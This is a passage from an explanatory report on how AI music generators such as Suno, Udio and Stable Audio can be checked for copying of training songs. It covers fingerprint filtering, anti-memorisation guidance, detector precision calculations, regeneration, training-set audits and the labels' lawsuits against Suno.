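| Before release | The developer or a fingerprinting company | The finished track with the training set or a catalogue | Copies below the threshold |
| After upload | The platform, using rights holders' files | The uploaded track with the platform's collection | New performances, and tracks nobody uploads |

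### Before training

According to Water & Music, Stable Audio's developers used Audible Magic's fingerprints to remove copyrighted music from collections such as Freesound, a site where people share recordings. An ordinary fingerprint suits this job because an unlicensed file usually contains the commercial recording itself. But the check would probably miss a home recording of somebody singing a copyrighted hit, as well as any recording that nobody had registered with Audible Magic.

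This kind of screening affects whose music a model can copy more than whether it copies. In the example from Messina and colleagues, Stable Audio Open followed a training recording almost moment by moment, and that recording was freely shared on Freesound.

Removing duplicates from the training data should reduce copying itself, as it did in the CIFAR-10 image experiment. The developer needs no outside catalogue for this. A recording fingerprint would have found the files that producers delivered twice to MixAudio's catalogue. It would mostly miss live versions and covers, which give the model further chances to learn the same tune. Version matching could group those, but keeping only one version of each song would discard a lot of useful music. A developer could instead keep them all and limit how often each song comes up in training.

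### At the prompt

In its defence against GEMA, Suno told the LG München I that it had a filter that reliably blocked copyrighted lyrics entered word for word. It also described limits on artist names, uploaded audio and producer tags, the short phrases some producers use to sign their tracks. GEMA replied that Suno had not yet introduced these measures when GEMA sued.

A week after the judgment, Suno's chief executive wrote in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (Shulman, 2026) that if a prompt names an artist, Suno replaces the name with a description of the music. Audible Magic and the lyrics company Musixmatch help to screen uploads and lyrics. *Suno's product chief details its AI safeguards* (Wieduwilt, 2026) lists a third supplier, ACRCloud.

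Matching is easiest at the upload filter, because a user who uploads a hit song supplies the recording that the fingerprint describes. Stable Audio 2.0 screens uploads with Audible Magic too. The main drawback is that the filter may block musicians from reworking their own released songs.

Filters on typed lyrics do not reliably stop a model from reproducing memorised songs.

Suno also says it left artist names out of its training metadata to discourage imitation, which may make it harder to request a particular singer's style. But the court found that Suno had paired its training recordings with metadata such as titles, genres and lyrics, so the older models could still learn to associate a title with a tune.

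### During generation

Anti-memorisation guidance, the method that Messina and colleagues applied to Stable Audio Open, checks the track while the model is still removing noise. At each of 100 steps, the system estimates the finished audio, computes its CLAP embedding and finds the closest training clip. If the similarity is above a threshold, which varied between 0.4 and 0.5, it applies up to three corrections.

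One correction weakens the prompt's influence. The model normally estimates the noise both with and without the prompt, and multiplies the difference by 7 to make the music follow the prompt more closely. The correction subtracts six times the similarity from that factor, so a similarity of 0.6 lowers it from 7 to 3.4. Another correction steers the model away from the written description of the closest clip, and the last steers it away from the clip's embedding.

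Messina and colleagues tested each correction separately. In the table, fit to the prompt is the CLAP similarity between the prompt and the generated audio.

| Correction | Similarity to training clips | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Weaker prompt | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Away from the clip's description | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Away from the clip itself | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.14 |

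Steering away from the clip accounted for nearly all of the drop in similarity. Adding the other two corrections lowered similarity by only another 0.01 but cut the fit to the prompt from 0.20 to 0.14. Three of the four automatic measures of sound quality improved with all three corrections, so the main drawback is that the music follows the prompt less closely.

Part of this loss may come from the test itself. Each prompt was the description of a training clip, and CLAP places a clip close to its description, so moving the output away from the clip tends to move it away from the prompt too. The loss might be smaller for users who write their own prompts.

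A more serious problem is that the method relies on CLAP to determine when to intervene. CLAP did so poorly in the MixAudio test that guidance based on it could disturb many original tracks and leave a copied melody unchanged. A version matching system might be a better trigger, but nobody has published a test of one in this role. The method also needs up to 100 searches per track, while a check on the finished track needs only one. Messina and colleagues worked with 6,000 training tracks, whereas Suno has said it trained on tens of millions.

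### Matching the finished track before release

An operator can search for matches to the finished track before the user receives it. However, the LG München I found that Suno's users can start listening before the song is fully generated. A check on the complete track would then come too late to stop them from hearing a copied chorus. The operator could delay playback, check each passage as it appears, or run the check only when somebody wants to download or publish the song. The last option requires fewer searches and still stops most copies from spreading.

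Because memorised outputs are probably rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. If r is the share of outputs that are memorised, R is the detector's recall, and f is the share of clean outputs that it flags by mistake, then

precision = rR / (rR + (1 − r)f)

Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is memorised, recall is 0.9, and the detector flags 0.1% of clean outputs. A million outputs contain 100 memorised ones, of which the detector finds 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, or about 8%.

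To reach 90% precision, the detector could raise at most 10 false alarms per million outputs, or about 1 in 100,000. No published test of a music detector has shown a rate close to this. With the threshold used in the MixAudio test, musicDNA wrongly matched 30 of the 962 stems that were not confirmed copies, or about 3%. A stricter threshold would lower this rate, but it would have to fall by a factor of 3,000 without the detector missing too many true copies.

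Such a low rate is also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, an operator would have to test about 300,000 tracks known to be clean and see no false alarms.

A second check is a more practical way to raise precision. A slower system could compare each flagged track with its match in detail. If it kept 95% of the true copies and rejected 99% of the false alarms, about 86 true copies and 10 false alarms would remain from the original 1,090 flags, and precision would be close to 90%. Precision would improve much less if both systems made the same mistakes, such as confusing songs with the same chord progression.

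### Review, blocking and regeneration

People can do the second check. If a service makes a million tracks a day and 1,090 are flagged, reviewing each for three minutes takes about 55 hours, or seven people working eight-hour days. A large company can afford that, but users expect a song within seconds, so a reviewer can't decide whether to release it while they wait. Review makes more sense after an automatic block, when a user complains, or before the operator pays a rights holder.

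Blocking is simple, but it usually denies the user a song because of a false alarm, and the decision would be even harder to dispute than a Content ID claim.

Regeneration is a gentler response, in which the system discards the flagged track and makes another. A false alarm uses a little computing time, and the user may never notice. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the service would remake only about one clean track in a thousand. A precision of 8% is therefore acceptable for regeneration, though it would be far too low for paying royalties or accusing a user of copying.

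The weakness of regeneration is that some inputs produce the same copy repeatedly, as Neutune's did in all eight attempts. Suppose every attempt produces a copy and the detector misses 10% of them at random. A single attempt has a 10% chance of slipping through, but if the system keeps trying up to eight times, the chance that it eventually releases a copy is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

A detector that recognises a copy once will probably recognise it again, as musicDNA did, so the true figure should be lower. Even so, after two or three flags for the same source, it would be better to change the inputs or refuse the request than to keep trying.

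### After upload

Platforms can check a generated track the same way they check any other upload. Some distributors, the companies that deliver independent musicians' songs to streaming services, now check tracks before release. SoundOn, which has 1.1 million registered artists, blocks tracks by fingerprint without waiting for a complaint, according to The AI Musicpreneur.

A check at the platform where music is uploaded applies to every generator, including open models that people run on their own computers. It works best on hit songs and on outputs that preserve the original sound. The platform has no access to the prompt or the training data, so it can't tell a memorised song from a deliberate cover.

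Udio's partnership with Audible Magic uses a different reference collection, made up of Udio's own tracks. Since 2025, Udio has been introducing a system that fingerprints each track when it is made and registers it with Audible Magic, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*. Streaming services can then recognise the track as Udio's. Audible Magic's announcement (2025) also mentions checking for infringements in its title, but the system it describes is the registry.

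A registry like this could lead a platform to label a musician's own track as AI-made. If the generator closely copies a recording, the fingerprint registered for its output would resemble the original's. Searching a catalogue of existing music before registering each output would reduce this risk.

### Training set or catalogue

The developer's training set is the better reference collection for finding memorisation, since it contains exactly what the model could have memorised. A rights holders' catalogue is more useful for avoiding legal trouble, because a track that closely resembles a famous song is a risk whether or not the model trained on it. Catalogues also usually have better information about owners. An operator that has the resources for both searches should run them and record which one produced each match.

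Outsiders can buy access to a catalogue, but they normally need the developer's consent or a court order to search the training set. Universal and Sony obtained access to Suno's training set through their 2024 lawsuit. Their experts spent two weeks in a secure room at the offices of Suno's lawyers, fingerprinting every audio file, and then sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic for matching. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit*, Suno agreed to the fingerprinting in June 2025 and withdrew its consent in July, and the two sides agreed on the terms in October. The work began on 3 November and finished on 2 January 2026.

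The argument over access to Suno's training data took longer than the search itself. The labels say they found millions of their recordings, but they then had to match the results to copyright registrations, partly by hand, and asserted claims over only 61,026 works. Sony says a similar search of Udio's data found hundreds of thousands. Suno could have run the same search before training at little extra cost, since it was processing tens of millions of recordings anyway.

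The search shows which recordings Suno used, but not which ones its models memorised. To find the memorised ones, an auditor would have to search the training set for generated tracks. The same arrangement could work with version-matching embeddings, because the developer could release them without handing over any audio.

Voluntary audits are less intrusive. BMAT, a music-monitoring company, has been developing a certificate based on scanning training sets against its own fingerprints. The non-profit Fairly Trained certifies companies whose data is licensed, openly available, in the public domain or their own. Water & Music say it is unclear how technically rigorous such schemes are. Fairly Trained once removed an image generator from its list after questions about the generator's training data, but did not explain why its original review had not raised them.

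### What the licensing deals provide for

Udio settled with Universal Music Group in October 2025 and has since signed licences with Warner, Merlin and Kobalt. Under the Universal deal, songs made on Udio stay inside its app. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reports that users can't upload them to streaming services or use them in their own content. In their joint announcement, Udio and Universal also promised "fingerprinting, filtering, and other measures", but did not specify whether Udio would compare its outputs with existing songs.

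These restrictions limit the spread of a copied song, but they also keep it away from the fingerprint checks that other platforms run on uploads. Only Udio and anyone it gives access to can check for copies inside the app.

Suno still allows downloads, up to a monthly limit. It settled with Warner in November 2025 and later signed deals with BMG and Believe. On 9 September 2026 it released its v6 models and retired the older ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). The partners receive a share of Suno's revenue and choose which recordings to hand over for training.

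That last term makes a new kind of audit possible. Warner knows which recordings it supplied, so it could generate tracks with v6 and search them for copies of those recordings without seeing the rest of Suno's data. The audit would need version matching, and Warner's prompts might fail to trigger a memorised song, but Warner would avoid the months of argument that Universal and Sony faced.

Rights holders are also preparing to search for generated copies themselves. Universal and Sony have said they would use SoundPatrol's neural fingerprints to identify generated tracks related to their recordings.

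### The lawsuit over Suno v6

Universal and Sony sued Suno again on 18 September 2026, nine days after v6 came out. The complaint lists 60,202 recordings, which the labels say they identified after getting access to Suno's training data. They filed a new case because the judge had refused to let them add 61,026 works to the first one, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, damages would be about $9 billion.

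The labels also allege that Suno trained v6 on data from users' interactions with its older models, which they say it built by copying recordings without permission. 葉 (2026), in *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」*, reports that the labels call v6 the "fruit of the poisonous tree" and say that training a new model on an infringing model's output launders the infringement.

Suno denies this. Its product chief, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that the company trained v6 from scratch on different data, with none from Universal or Sony. Suno says the user data consists of preferences. The service makes two versions of each song and learns from which one the user prefers.

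A preference between two tracks carries at most one bit of information, far too little to hold a melody. However, a model that learns from preferences usually has to process the tracks too, and for Suno's v6, an older model may have generated them. If one of those tracks contained a memorised chorus and many users preferred it, v6 could in principle learn the chorus without training on the original recording. Suno's terms of service allow it to use generated tracks to improve its models, but that doesn't show that it trained v6 on them.

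Matching could test part of the labels' claim. An ordinary fingerprint search of v6's training data would show whether it contains Universal or Sony recordings. Any generated tracks in the data would also need version matching. Finding no matches would not settle the legal question, because the labels object to using the older models' output even where it copies no particular song.
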